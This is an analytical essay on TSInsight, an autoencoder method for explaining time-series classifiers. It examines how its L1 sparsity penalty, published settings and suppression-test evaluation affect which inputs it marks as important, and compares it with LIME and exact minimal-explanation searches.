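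Raising β to 0.3 gives (0, 1.08, 0, 0) with a probability of 0.90. This barely removes the irrelevant 3, because the threshold for ignored entries, β/(2γ), is now exactly 3. If the first entry had been 4, it would have stayed in the output with a value of 1. To remove every irrelevant entry, a fixed threshold must be at least as large as the largest of them, and a threshold that high may remove relevant entries too.

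The weak reconstruction term also doesn't stop the autoencoder from inventing evidence. With γ = 0.05 and β = 0.2, the input (3, 0, 1, 0.1) gives the output (1.00, 0.74, 0.37, 0), so the second entry is still larger than the third even though it was zero in the recording. By the zero condition, an entry that starts at zero becomes non-zero whenever |g_i| exceeds β, whatever the value of γ, and a larger γ only makes the invented value smaller.

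### Amplitude and the number of entries

*Enhancing Sparsity by Reweighted L1 Minimization* (Candès, Wakin and Boyd, 2007) gives an example in which minimizing the L1 norm and minimizing the L0 count select different vectors. The example's two equations are satisfied by (0, 1, 0), which has one non-zero entry, and by (⅓, 0, ⅓), which has two. Minimizing the L1 norm selects the second vector because its entries sum to ⅔ instead of 1.

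To fix this, they give each entry its own penalty weight, large for small entries and small for large ones, so that the total penalty is closer to a count of the non-zero entries. The right weights depend on the unknown answer, so they solve the problem once with equal weights, compute new weights from the result, and repeat. In one test, they recovered a signal of 512 values, 130 of them non-zero, from 256 measurements. The first pass set 15 of the non-zero values to zero and made 141 zeros non-zero. One reweighting reduced these errors to 6 and 132, and a second removed them all.

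In the autoencoder method, reweighting would address the wrong problem, because it lowers the penalty on large entries and so makes the irrelevant 3 even more likely to survive. Penalizing the number of nonzero entries wouldn't reliably remove it either. Erasing an ignored entry adds γx_i² to the reconstruction term, and if the entry is large enough, this exceeds the fixed penalty for keeping it.

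Among relevant entries, the L1 penalty also favours those that add the most to the score per unit of amplitude. In the four-entry example, the third entry needs twice the value of the second to add the same amount to the score, so the penalty favours the second. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the same effect inside sparse autoencoders, where several learned features can reproduce one strong direction in a model's internal state. A feature that points only partly in that direction needs a larger activation to contribute as much, so an L1 penalty favours features aligned with it. In both cases, the favoured entry or feature may not be the one that made the contribution in the original input.

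### Surviving values shrink

Soft-thresholding also lowers the values it keeps. Every surviving entry that the classifier ignores loses β/(2γ), which is why the irrelevant 3 became 1.00. An entry that the classifier uses can shrink less if the size of g_i is below β, keep its value if the two are equal, or grow if the size of g_i is above β.

This *shrinkage* is well known in sparse autoencoders, where the penalty applies to the internal code. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explains that training can lower the total loss by making the reconstruction slightly less accurate in exchange for a smaller L1 term. The nonzero activations therefore end up too small, though not necessarily fewer.

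*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a way to measure the effect by holding the decoder and the set of active code values fixed, then adjusting only the sizes of those values to get the best reconstruction. The values tended to rise in models trained with an L1 penalty, but not in models that keep the k largest activations and have no such penalty. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) repeated the test and found that the refitted values were nearly a quarter larger on average, and that this closed 91% of the reconstruction gap.

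In the four-entry example, the classifier gives the output (1.00, 1.32, 0, 0) a probability of 0.93. The same refit restores the original values at the two surviving positions, and the resulting (3, 2, 0, 0) gets a probability of 0.98, compared with 0.993 for the whole input. Shrinkage therefore caused most of the lost confidence, and erasing the third entry caused the rest. So a drop in the classifier's confidence on z doesn't by itself show that the autoencoder removed something the classifier needed.

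Shrinkage matters less for the ranking of entries. Soft-thresholding shrinks every ignored entry that survives by the same amount, so these entries keep their input order.

### One network for many recordings

An autoencoder uses the same weights for every recording, so changing one weight alters many entries in many recordings, and the autoencoder can't set each entry separately. At a minimum of the loss, the slopes balance for each weight when its effects on all those entries are added up, but they needn't balance at each entry. An entry can therefore vanish even if it is above the threshold, or survive even if it is below it.

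Whether an entry is erased or kept depends partly on what the autoencoder can represent. Suppose the code between encoder and decoder holds 20 numbers and a recording has 150 entries. The autoencoder can reproduce patterns that many recordings share, such as a regular wave, but not 150 independent fluctuations. The best prediction for a fluctuation it can't encode is the average value, which is close to zero in standardised data. Such entries therefore vanish even without the L1 penalty (β = 0), although the classifier may have used them.

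A shared encoder can also miss the best answer for an individual input, even when a direct search would find it. The literature on sparse autoencoders calls this shortfall an amortisation gap, as in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). Tuning TSInsight's autoencoder on a single recording should narrow the gap, but it would also make the output more prone to the free-output formula's faults, including invented evidence.

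### The published settings

Siddiqui and colleagues list γ and β for all eight of their datasets, so we can calculate the threshold below which the penalty erases an ignored entry. Their equation sums the squared errors, but software often averages them. If the L1 norm is still a sum, averaging the errors divides the effective γ by the number of entries and multiplies the threshold by the same number.

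| Dataset | Entries | γ | β | Threshold with summed squared error | Threshold with averaged squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic anomaly | 150 | 1.0 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.075 |
| WESAD | 5,600 | 2.0 | 0.00001 | 0.0000025 | 0.014 |
| Character trajectories | 618 | 0.25 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.124 |
| FordA | 500 | 2.0 | 0.0001 | 0.000025 | 0.0125 |
| Forest cover | 500 | 4.0 | 0.0001 | 0.0000125 | 0.00625 |
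| Electric devices | 150 | 4.0 | 0.0001 | 0.0000125 | 0.0019 |
| ECG thorax | 750 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 0.375 |
| UWave gesture | 946 | 4.0 | 0.0005 | 0.0000625 | 0.059 |

These thresholds are low. If the readings roughly follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a threshold of 0.0005 would erase about 0.04% of the ignored readings in the synthetic data, and 0.0000125 would erase about 0.001% of those in the forest cover data. Averaging the squared error raises the shares to about 6% and 0.5%. Yet Siddiqui and colleagues report that TSInsight "suppressed most of the input" on these two datasets.

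With the synthetic data's settings, γ = 1 and β = 0.001, the formula barely changes the four-entry example, giving an output of (2.9995, 2.006, 1.003, 0.0995). No entry has vanished, and the two that the classifier uses have grown slightly. Ranking entries by the size of this output would give the same order as ranking them by the size of the input, which Siddiqui and colleagues tested as a simple baseline. They found that TSInsight performed much better than the other methods on the synthetic data, so the free-output formula with the published weights probably doesn't fully explain what the trained autoencoder did.

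The code may have scaled the terms of the loss differently from the equation. Siddiqui and colleagues call the autoencoder's ordinary loss a mean-squared error, but their equation sums over entries, so the averaged column may be the more realistic one. Their training settings also list β as "Activation regularization (L1)", which sounds like a penalty attached to the output layer separately from the main loss, and that penalty could have its own scaling. If the code summed the L1 norm over a whole batch of 256 recordings but averaged the other terms, the thresholds would rise another 256-fold, to 19.2 for the synthetic data and 1.6 for forest cover. Thresholds that high would be enough to erase most ignored readings, but nothing in the paper shows that the code worked this way.

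Another possibility is that most of the input was already close to zero. This could well be true of the synthetic data, where the anomalies are isolated spikes and scaling could leave ordinary readings small beside them. It fits the forest cover data less well, because most of the singular values there were near zero. An autoencoder that copied small values would still respond to changes in them, so its singular values would be near one.

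A narrow code would also make the output respond in only a few directions, since an autoencoder with 20 code values can respond in at most 20 directions at any one input. But before tuning, the plain autoencoder reproduced the forest cover example, so it seems to have had enough capacity for that recording. The singular values also fell more sharply for TSInsight than for the older method, which had no sparsity penalty. If both used the same architecture, capacity alone can't explain the difference.

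A mixture of loss scaling and limited capacity seems the most likely explanation for the forest cover results, and small inputs may account for much of the effect on the synthetic data. Incomplete training could also contribute, given how often the network failed to converge. The size of each loss term at the end of training would help distinguish these causes, but Siddiqui and colleagues report only the terms' weights. Until someone checks the code or repeats the runs, readers can't work out from the published β how large an irrelevant reading has to be to survive.

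### Weights taken from the classifier's gradient

Since a single β charges every entry the same price per unit, an obvious improvement is to charge more for entries that the classifier doesn't use. Siddiqui and colleagues tried this in the automatic version of their method, the one that worked less well than setting the weights by hand. They compute the gradient of the classifier's last layer with respect to each input entry, and rescale the results so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1. This gives each entry an importance I_i. The reconstruction weight is then γ_i = I_i, and the sparsity weight is β_i = 1 − I_i. The two terms become

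C · Σ β_i |z_i| + Σ γ_i² (x_i − z_i)²

with C = 10. The reconstruction weight appears squared because the formula multiplies the difference by γ_i before squaring it. Leaving out the classification term as before, entry i vanishes if |x_i| is at most C·β_i/(2γ_i²), so the threshold now depends on relevance:

| Importance I_i | Threshold |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 450 |

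In the four-entry example, the gradients of the score are 0, 2, 1 and 0, so the importances are 0, 1, 0.5 and 0. The output is (0, 2.02, 0, 0), with a probability of 0.98. This is clearly better than the result from either setting of the uniform penalty, because the irrelevant 3 is removed and the second entry keeps almost its original value. The third entry still becomes 0 because its value of 1 is far below its threshold of 10.

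Relevance here means the effect of a very small change to the entry, as measured by the gradient. The gradient's sign also causes a problem, because the formula for importance shows no absolute value in the 2020 preprint, the 2021 article or Mercier's thesis. Taken literally, the formula ranks a strongly negative gradient below a gradient of zero. If the classifier's score were 2x₂ − x₃, the gradients would be 0, 2, −1 and 0, and the importances ⅓, 1, 0 and ⅓. The third entry would get the heaviest penalty, even though the classifier uses it.

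The printed formula may simply omit an absolute value. TSInsight cites an importance measure from TSViz, an earlier tool by the same group for visualising time-series networks. In Mercier's account of TSViz, the absolute value is taken before rescaling. Siddiqui and colleagues also take absolute values when they use the gradient as a competing attribution method.

In their experiments, Siddiqui and colleagues also replaced the separate β for each instance with an average saliency value, so that the penalty wouldn't harm the classifier's performance too much. They don't specify what they averaged over. If they averaged over the entries of a recording, every entry has the same β, and relevance affects the threshold only through γ_i.

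On that reading, the average β in the four-entry example is 0.625. Multiplying it by C = 10 makes the penalty strong enough to erase every entry, including the second, and the probability falls to 0.5. Siddiqui and colleagues, however, introduced C because the sparsity term was too small relative to the reconstruction term. This is another sign that the code may have scaled the terms differently from the printed formula. Here the sparsity term seems to have been weaker than the formula implies, which would make the strong suppression under the hand-set weights harder to explain.

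## What did the experiments on time series find?

The case for TSInsight depends on its results, because the published weights don't settle which entries the autoencoder erases. Siddiqui and colleagues tested it on eight datasets, compared it with other attribution methods, and measured the classifier's accuracy with and without the autoencoder.

### The datasets and the rival methods

One dataset is the synthetic machine data, and the other seven come from real measurements.

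| Dataset | What the recordings contain | Training recordings | Test recordings | Steps | Channels | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic anomaly | machine sensors, some with a spike | 45,000 | 10,000 | 50 | 3 | 2 |
| Electric devices | household electricity use | 6,244 | 7,711 | 50 | 3 | 7 |
| Character trajectories | pen position and force in handwriting | 1,383 | 869 | 206 | 3 | 20 |
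| FordA | a car subsystem | 2,520 | 1,320 | 500 | 1 | 2 |
| Forest cover | terrain measurements | 107,110 | 65,580 | 50 | 10 | 2 |
| ECG thorax | fetal heart signals | 1,244 | 1,965 | 750 | 1 | 42 |
| WESAD | body sensors during stress, amusement or neither | 5,929 | 1,697 | 700 | 8 | 3 |
| UWave gesture | movement of a hand | 624 | 3,582 | 946 | 1 | 8 |

The table lists the electric devices data with 50 steps and three channels, but in another chapter of his thesis, Mercier lists the same dataset with 96 steps and one channel. The figures in the table are the same as for the synthetic data, so they may be a copying error. If so, each recording has 96 entries instead of 150.

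Siddiqui and colleagues compared 11 ways of ranking a recording's entries by importance. TSInsight and the older method of Palacio and colleagues rank entries by the absolute size of the autoencoder's output. *Input magnitude* ranks them by the absolute size of the readings, without using the classifier. *Occlusion sensitivity* hides three entries at a time and measures how far the classifier's confidence in its prediction falls.

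The other seven methods use the classifier's gradients:

- The plain gradient measures the effect of a very small change to each entry.
- Gradient × input multiplies that effect by the entry's value.
- Integrated gradients averages the gradient over 100 steps between an all-zero recording and the real one.
- SmoothGrad averages it over 100 noisy copies of the recording.
- Guided backpropagation discards negative signals on their way back through the network.
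- GradCAM scores positions by the activity of the network's most influential filters.
- Guided GradCAM multiplies the scores from GradCAM and guided backpropagation.

A random ranking and the complete recording serve as reference points.

The comparison uses the *suppression test*. The researchers keep the entries that a method ranks highest, suppress the rest, and give the result to the original classifier. They repeat this with different amounts of suppression to produce an accuracy curve. If the ranking is good, accuracy stays high even when few entries remain. The kept entries have their original values, so the test uses TSInsight's output only as a ranking. Shrinkage therefore has no direct effect on the classifier, and any value the autoencoder invented is replaced by the recorded one.

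### Results of the suppression test

Siddiqui and colleagues report that TSInsight did clearly better than the other methods on four datasets: character trajectories, ECG thorax, FordA and the synthetic data. Occlusion was one of the strongest competing methods throughout. They point out that occlusion is very similar to the suppression test, since both remove entries and look at the effect. However, occlusion is slow. It can need thousands of runs of the classifier for a WESAD recording, which has 5,600 entries, while a tuned autoencoder needs a single pass.

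On WESAD, none of the methods that usually did best ranked near the top. Siddiqui and colleagues attribute this to the "extremely different nature of the dataset", which doesn't explain much. Another possible reason is that the classifier, which is 99.94% accurate, may be almost certain about nearly every recording. Its gradients would then be close to zero, and hiding three entries out of 5,600 would barely change its confidence. That would leave gradient methods, occlusion and TSInsight's classification term with little signal to use.

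Where TSInsight failed to keep accuracy high, almost all the purely gradient-based methods also did poorly. This makes sense because the autoencoder learns what the classifier needs through the same gradients. Guided backpropagation, which alters the gradients, did better in those cases.

Siddiqui and colleagues also call TSInsight the most competitive method on average. This is hard to check because the results appear as curves, with no table of scores or averages. The curves come from five random runs, but the article doesn't specify what varied between them, and it reports no statistical test of the differences.

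### What a high score depends on

The article doesn't name the value that replaces suppressed entries, but it is almost certainly zero, because Siddiqui and colleagues warn that suppression will lower accuracy unless the signal is already sparse, meaning mostly zeros. Using zero gives TSInsight an advantage. Its tuning penalises non-zero outputs and rewards the right class on what remains, so its training resembles the test, whereas the plain gradient measures the effect of small changes to a complete recording. A different fill, such as the nearest kept value, could change the ranking of the methods. The FordA results need particular caution because Baer and colleagues found that, for one of their networks, the choice of which entries to replace with zeros made almost no difference in about half the recordings.

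Zero fill also favours large entries, whatever the classifier does. If we keep one entry of (0.2, 3, −0.2, 0.1) and set the others to zero, keeping the 3 changes the recording least. However many entries we keep, choosing the largest in magnitude changes the recording least, in both L1 and L2 distance. Input magnitude therefore has a built-in advantage in this test, and TSInsight shares it to the extent that its output preserves the order of the input's amplitudes. The gap between TSInsight and input magnitude is the best measure of what TSInsight's training added. Siddiqui and colleagues include input magnitude in their comparison but don't discuss how it did.

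Another useful baseline would be the autoencoder before tuning. Siddiqui and colleagues list training settings of 256 recordings per batch and at most 50 passes through the data. If these settings applied to the tuning, the autoencoder had at most 150 weight updates on UWave gesture, 250 on ECG thorax, 300 on character trajectories and 500 on FordA, compared with about 21,000 on forest cover. TSInsight led on all of the four datasets with few updates except UWave gesture. On the three where it led, its autoencoder may still have been quite close to the untuned one, which copies its input and so would rank inputs mostly by magnitude.

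The gradient methods may have been at an unfair disadvantage. Siddiqui and colleagues aimed occlusion and the two GradCAM methods at the predicted class, but computed the plain gradient for all classes together. An entry can then get a high score because it helps distinguish two classes unrelated to the prediction. This could matter most when there are many classes, and two of TSInsight's four wins came on datasets with 20 and 42 classes. The researchers also set γ and β by hand for each dataset, while the rival methods had no comparable tuning.

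Finally, some recordings don't test the ranking. If the classifier labels an all-zero recording "normal", a normal recording will probably keep its label whichever entries remain. Later experiments by Mercier suggest that this affects results on the synthetic data. He removed entries from the most important to the least and averaged the accuracy over the whole process. A good ranking should make accuracy fall sharply, but the average stayed between 0.76 and 0.78 for all six methods he compared. Removing the spikes probably makes anomalous recordings look normal and leaves normal ones as they were, so only the anomalous minority can distinguish a good ranking from a bad one.

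### Accuracy with the autoencoder in place

Siddiqui and colleagues also measured the classifier's accuracy when it receives the decoded output instead of the recording. They report accuracy as a percentage, so multiplying the change by the number of test recordings gives how many more or fewer the classifier got right.

| Dataset | Classifier alone | With autoencoder | Net change in correct recordings |
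|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic anomaly | 98.01% | 98.13% | +12 |
| Electric devices | 65.14% | 65.74% | +46 |
| Character trajectories | 97.01% | 97.24% | +2 |
| FordA | 91.74% | 93.26% | +20 |
| Forest cover | 95.79% | 96.26% | about +310 |
| ECG thorax | 86.01% | 84.07% | −38 |
| WESAD | 99.94% | 99.76% | −3 |
| UWave gesture | 91.76% | 92.29% | +19 |

Accuracy rose on six datasets and fell on two, though the changes on character trajectories and WESAD amount to only two or three recordings. Overall, the classifier does about as well on the decoded output as on the original, which is good evidence that the autoencoder keeps enough information to identify the class. Siddiqui and colleagues say they designed TSInsight for interpretability and expect accuracy to drop in many cases, depending on how strongly the penalty enforces sparsity.

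The forest cover figures are hard to interpret because anomalies are rare. Only about 0.9% of the data points are anomalous, and the article doesn't report how many of the 50-step recordings are anomalous. If a similar share of recordings is anomalous, a classifier that labeled every recording "normal" would be about 99% accurate, which is better than the real classifier did with or without the autoencoder.

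An explanation of a classifier should keep its predictions, including the wrong ones. The classifier here is frozen, so a rise in accuracy means that some predictions changed, which is a drawback in an explanation method. The relevant measure is therefore the *agreement rate*, the share of recordings that the classifier assigns to the same class before and after the autoencoder processes them. Siddiqui and colleagues don't report it.

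The accuracies put only loose limits on the agreement rate, the share of test recordings for which the classifier makes the same prediction before and after decoding. On FordA, the classifier makes 109 errors on the original recordings and 89 on the decoded ones, so at least 20 predictions changed, and 198 changed if the two sets of errors don't overlap. The agreement rate is therefore between 85% and 98.5%. On electric devices, with 2,688 errors before decoding and 2,642 after, it is between 31% and 99.4%. The low ends of these ranges are unlikely, because a recording that is hard to classify in its original form probably stays hard after decoding.

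Without the agreement rate, we also can't tell whether the FordA gain is more than luck. Luck would be a very poor explanation if only 20 predictions changed and all became correct, but a plausible one if 100 changed for the better and 80 for the worse.

Such changes are likely because the training target is the dataset's label. If the target were the classifier's own prediction, perfect training would give full agreement and leave FordA's accuracy at 91.74%. With labels as the target, an engineer who wants to know why the classifier missed a fault might see a signal in which the classifier finds it.

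The suppression test has the same weakness if its curves measure accuracy against the labels, as the discussion of them implies. A ranking that preserved every FordA prediction would score 91.74%, but one that corrected some of the classifier's mistakes could score higher. Measuring agreement with the original predictions would fix this without extra runs of the classifier.

### The Jacobian and the choice of classifier

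Siddiqui and colleagues cite the near-zero singular values on forest cover as further evidence that the autoencoder suppresses most of the input. They computed these values from the Jacobian averaged over the whole test set, which can make the suppression look stronger than it is. Suppose an autoencoder copies exactly one of 50 entries in each recording, and copies each entry equally often across the test set. The Jacobian of any single recording has one singular value of 1 and 49 of 0. The average Jacobian has 50 singular values of 0.02, all close to zero, even though the autoencoder copies one entry perfectly every time. The singular values of individual recordings would show more directly how much of the input the autoencoder lets through.

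Siddiqui and colleagues argue in their abstract that this contraction makes TSInsight an effective tool for interpretability, but that doesn't follow, because an autoencoder could respond to very little of its input and still respond to the wrong part.

Siddiqui and colleagues also tried TSInsight on two kinds of classifier. A *convolutional network* applies small filters along the whole recording, and an *LSTM* (long short-term memory network) reads the recording one step at a time while updating an internal memory. In their example, importance was spread evenly over the recording for the convolutional network and was highest at the last point for the LSTM. They attribute this difference to the LSTM's memory of past steps, and conclude that TSInsight finds the important regions with either architecture.

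Another explanation fits the LSTM result equally well. The autoencoder processes the whole recording before it produces any output, so it can put evidence for the class wherever the classifier responds most strongly. If the LSTM is most sensitive to the last step, a large output there may reflect that sensitivity even if the last reading did not matter in the original recording. Replacing only the last reading and checking whether the prediction changes would help distinguish the two explanations. The even spread for the convolutional network also counts against a method meant to find a small region.

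### Later versions and later tests

Siddiqui and colleagues changed their claims about TSInsight between versions of the paper. In the abstract of the version for ICLR 2020, a machine-learning conference, they list adversarial robustness (resistance to small input changes designed to mislead a classifier) among its properties. In their 2020 preprint, they describe the robustness gains as slight and inconsistent across datasets and strong attacks, and leave out the robustness results. They did not name the four datasets on which TSInsight led until the 2021 article.

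No public reviews of the ICLR version have turned up, and it isn't clear that the conference accepted the paper. ML Anthology's *ICLR 2020* (2020) includes it, but that list has 825 papers, and Synced (2019) reported that the conference had accepted 687.

No independent retest of TSInsight has turned up. *Anomaly Attribution of Multivariate Time Series using Counterfactual Reasoning* (2021), an outside paper, describes TSInsight as related work and repeats the claim that it keeps the important features and discards the others.

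Mercier's thesis repeats the 2021 accuracies and suppression results without a new test. Its concluding chapter describes TSInsight as a compression method that preserves important features much as attribution methods do. This is a more modest claim than clear superiority on four datasets. Mercier also notes that there is still no metric for the quality of a compressed input.

His group has since run two larger comparisons, both without TSInsight. Mercier, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *Time to Focus*, found no attribution method that stood out on every measure. The version in the thesis covers twelve methods, left untuned for the sake of fairness, and measures agreement with the original predictions. Starting from an all-zero recording, the researchers restored entries in order of importance until the classifier gave its original answer for 90% of 100 test recordings. These are the results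 for three datasets that the TSInsight study also used:

| Dataset | Entries needed, best method | Entries needed, worst method |
|---|---|---|
| UWave gesture | 9% | 61% |
| Character trajectories | 12% | 55% |
| FordA | 33% | 90% |

On FordA, even the best ranking needed about 165 of the 500 entries. Either many FordA predictions have no small sufficient region when the other entries are set to zero, or none of the twelve methods is good at finding one. TSInsight's score on this measure would be especially informative here because FordA is one of the four datasets where it won.

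The other comparison is in *TimeREISE* (2022), which introduces a method that hides many random parts of a recording and scores each entry by the classifier's confidence when that entry is visible. The paper tests the method on 17 datasets, among them six of the eight used for TSInsight, including all four on which TSInsight led. It compares the method with five others, including occlusion but not TSInsight. Mercier reports that as entries of FordA recordings were restored, most important first, accuracy averaged 0.944 with TimeREISE's ranking and 0.849 with occlusion's. So TSInsight is not the only method that beats occlusion on FordA, and nobody has shown which of the two newer methods does better there.

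### Tests with a known answer

A more direct test is to place the evidence at known positions in the data and check whether an attribution method finds it. Ismail and colleagues built a set of such benchmarks in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (2020). According to the paper's published NeurIPS reviews, they found that common attribution methods produce poor results on time series and proposed a way to improve them. The meta-review noted a "definite lack" of datasets with known answers.

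TSInsight's synthetic data could have served this purpose, since its creators know where every spike is. But Siddiqui and colleagues give only a single example, in which every method found the spike, and don't score the methods across the anomalous test recordings. Even a perfect score would leave some doubt, because a classifier might also use the ordinary readings around a spike.

Researchers have become more careful about how they alter recordings when they evaluate attributions without known answers. The usual test measures how the alteration affects the prediction. *Introducing the Attribution Stability Indicator* (Schlegel and Keim, 2023) adds two correlations, one between the original and altered recordings and one between their attributions, so that the measure also accounts for how much the alteration changed the recording.

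Researchers also choose fills with a physical meaning. *Towards Interpretable Damage Detection based on Aerodynamic Pressure Measurements* (2026) applies integrated gradients to pressure readings from an airfoil with three different baselines. The first is all zeros, which represents an airfoil with no aerodynamic load. The second removes each channel's offset but keeps its variation over time, and the third keeps only each channel's average. Each baseline tests for a different kind of information, and a test with zeros alone can't separate them.

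In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested explanations of models that predict outcomes such as death in hospital from 48 hours of intensive-care records. They measured how far the prediction moved when they removed the most important events and when they kept only those events. They either deleted the removed events or replaced them with the variable's median or the patient's nearest other reading of the same variable. They treat the last option as the most realistic. Their method did best on the removal measure for four of five models. The comparison included integrated gradients but not TSInsight.

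Yeo and colleagues used a clinical score of organ failure as partial ground truth and checked whether the explanations picked out medically severe readings. This tests whether an explanation is plausible to a doctor. If a model predicts death from something else, such as how often staff ordered a test, a faithful explanation of that model would score badly.

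## Is what survives the smallest and simplest explanation?

Besides their experiments, Siddiqui and colleagues offer an argument for the sparsity term. They call the size of the region that an attribution marks the complexity of the explanation, a term they take from earlier work, and they describe their method as a search for "the explanation with the least complexity". The argument needs four premises:

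- A useful explanation names as little of the input as possible.
- The complexity of an explanation is the size of the region it names.
- The L1 norm of the decoded output measures that size.
- Training finds the output with the lowest possible loss.

### What LIME's complexity penalty does

For the idea of complexity, Siddiqui and colleagues cite LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*. LIME makes many altered copies of an input, by removing words from a text or greying out patches of an image, and runs the classifier on each copy. It then fits a simple model g to the results, giving more weight to copies that are close to the original. The explanation is the g that minimises

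L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g)

where f is the classifier and π_x is the weighting by closeness. L measures how badly g imitates f near the input x, and Ω(g) measures how complex g is. For a linear model, Ω might be the number of non-zero weights.

This resembles TSInsight's loss, but TSInsight's penalty grows as the explanation gets more complex, whereas Ribeiro and colleagues only cap complexity in their experiments. They set Ω to infinity for a model with more than K non-zero weights and to zero for any other. If K is 10, the penalty is the same for three words as for ten, so LIME uses the extra words to imitate the classifier better. Ribeiro and colleagues want complexity to be "low enough to be interpretable by humans", not necessarily as low as possible.

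An example from the LIME paper shows why the difference matters. A model predicts flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A smallest sufficient region would leave out the absence of fatigue because it doesn't help keep the prediction, but a doctor deciding whether to trust the model would want to know about it.

In another example, a classifier separates newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on new posts. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which are unrelated to either subject. If "Posting" alone were enough to keep a prediction, the smallest explanation would contain only that word. An engineer who then removed it from the training data might get a classifier that relied on "Host" instead.

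LIME's standard of success also differs from sufficiency. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) compares LIME with an exact optimisation method on 16 benchmarks. LIME's linear models imitated the original model better on average over inputs near the one explained. But for inputs that shared the features named in the explanation, LIME was less reliable on 15 benchmarks and tied on the other. An explanation can therefore be short and imitate the classifier well without naming a region that keeps the prediction.

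LIME supports the premise that an explanation should be short enough to read, but not that it should be as short as possible.

### Where the L1 norm and the number of entries part

Ribeiro and colleagues can't solve their problem directly with a limit on the number of weights, so they use Lasso, a form of linear regression with an L1 penalty, to select K features. They then discard Lasso's weights and fit new ones without the penalty, so the L1 shrinkage doesn't affect the final weights. In TSInsight, by contrast, the penalised values are themselves the explanation.

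The L1 norm is the standard substitute for the L0 count because it is *convex*, which roughly means that its graph has a single valley. For entries between −1 and 1, it is the closest convex function that never exceeds the count. Outside that range, it can be far larger than the count.

A two-entry example shows the effect on the size of a region. Let x = (2, 2), and let the classifier turn the score 2x₁ + 2x₂ into a probability with the logistic function. Either entry is enough by itself, since with the other at zero the score is 4 and the probability is 0.98. The smallest sufficient region therefore has one entry. Now let the output take any values, with γ = 0.05 and β = 0.2, and compare the best output that keeps both entries with the best that keeps one:

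| Output | Probability | Classification term | Reconstruction term | Sparsity term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.80, 0.80) | 0.96 | 0.040 | 0.144 | 0.320 | 0.504 |
| (1.32, 0) | 0.93 | 0.069 | 0.223 | 0.264 | 0.556 |

The loss is lower when both entries are kept. The one-entry output has fewer nonzero entries and a smaller L1 norm, but erasing the second entry adds 0.20 to the reconstruction term, which outweighs the reduction in the sparsity penalty.

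Even without the reconstruction term, the L1 norm wouldn't favour a single entry. The classifier responds only to the sum of the entries, and for positive entries the L1 norm is also the sum. The outputs (1.10, 0) and (0.55, 0.55) therefore have the same loss, as does every other way of dividing 1.10 between two positive entries. With any positive γ, the even split has the lowest loss of these, because squaring penalises one large error more than two moderate ones.

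Adjusting β doesn't help either, because no value leaves exactly one entry. The whole loss is convex in this example and has a single minimum. The two entries play identical roles, so they must be equal at that minimum. With γ = 0.05, both survive if β is below 1.2 and both vanish if it is higher.

The two claims for TSInsight therefore conflict here: (0.80, 0.80) preserves everything the classifier uses, but it isn't the least complex explanation.

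### Subset-minimal and smallest regions

Even when size is a true count of entries, "smallest" can mean two things. Suppose a classifier labels a recording anomalous if "(a and b) or c" holds, where a, b and c are yes-or-no entries, and all three are true. The region {a, b} is *subset-minimal* because it is sufficient for the label, but would not be if either entry were dropped. The region {c} is also subset-minimal, and it is the *smallest* sufficient region because it has only one entry.

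A search that removes one entry at a time can end at either {a, b} or {c}. If it tries c first, it can drop c because a and b preserve the prediction, but then it has to keep both. If it starts with a, it can drop a and then b, which leaves {c}.

Gradient training can get stuck in a similar way. Suppose each entry has a mask value between 0 and 1, and the probability of "anomalous" is ab + c − abc, a smooth version of the rule. The loss is −log of this probability plus 0.2 times the sum of the mask values. It is 0.4 at (1, 1, 0) and 0.2 at (0, 0, 1). But any small change from (1, 1, 0) raises the loss, so training that comes close to this point stays there and returns the larger region. Training that starts from (1, 1, 1) does reach {c}, so the result depends on the starting point.

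A huge number of regions in an input can tie for smallest. If a classifier needs any 3 of 10 similar spikes to call a recording anomalous, there are 120 smallest regions. If it needs any 10 of 20, there are 184,756. In the first case, each smallest region shows three spikes and leaves out seven that are just as good. A reader who sees one region might conclude that those seven don't matter, although they would be enough to keep the prediction the same if the three displayed spikes were removed.

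Something similar can happen with photographs. *EXP-CAM* (Suhail, Anand and Sethi, 2025) trains a small network for each image to produce a mask that keeps the classifier's prediction. For a picture with several zucchini, the mask kept only one of them, and the classifier's confidence rose from 0.59 to 0.89. Another zucchini might have worked just as well, but the mask doesn't show this. Suhail and colleagues accept that a classifier learns many decision rules and that any one of them may be enough for a given input. They present it as an advantage that their method can generate several explanations by changing the weights in the loss.

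### How exact searches work

To guarantee that a region is sufficient and minimal, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva translate a neural network into constraints and use a solver to check regions in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018). The solver looks for an input that matches the original on the region but is classified differently. If no such input exists, the region is sufficient whatever fills the rest of the input.

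The algorithm for finding a subset-minimal region removes entries one at a time and puts an entry back whenever the solver finds a counterexample, which takes one solver call per entry. The algorithm for finding a smallest region uses the counterexamples to narrow its search. For each counterexample, every sufficient region must contain at least one of the entries that were changed. The algorithm collects these requirements and always tries a smallest region that meets them all.

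For "(a and b) or c", the search might go like this:

| Region tried | Counterexample changes | New requirement |
|---|---|---|
| none | a, b and c | include a, b or c |
| {a} | b and c | include b or c |
| {b} | a and c | include a or c |
| {c} | none exists | {c} is a smallest region |

In the worst case, the number of solver calls grows exponentially with the number of entries. Ignatiev and colleagues searched for both subset-minimal and smallest regions on twelve small datasets, with a limit of 1,800 seconds per dataset. The search for smallest regions finished on nine of them. In their results for those nine, subset-minimal regions average 58% of the features and smallest regions average 53%. They conclude that the extra time for the smallest regions is hard to justify.

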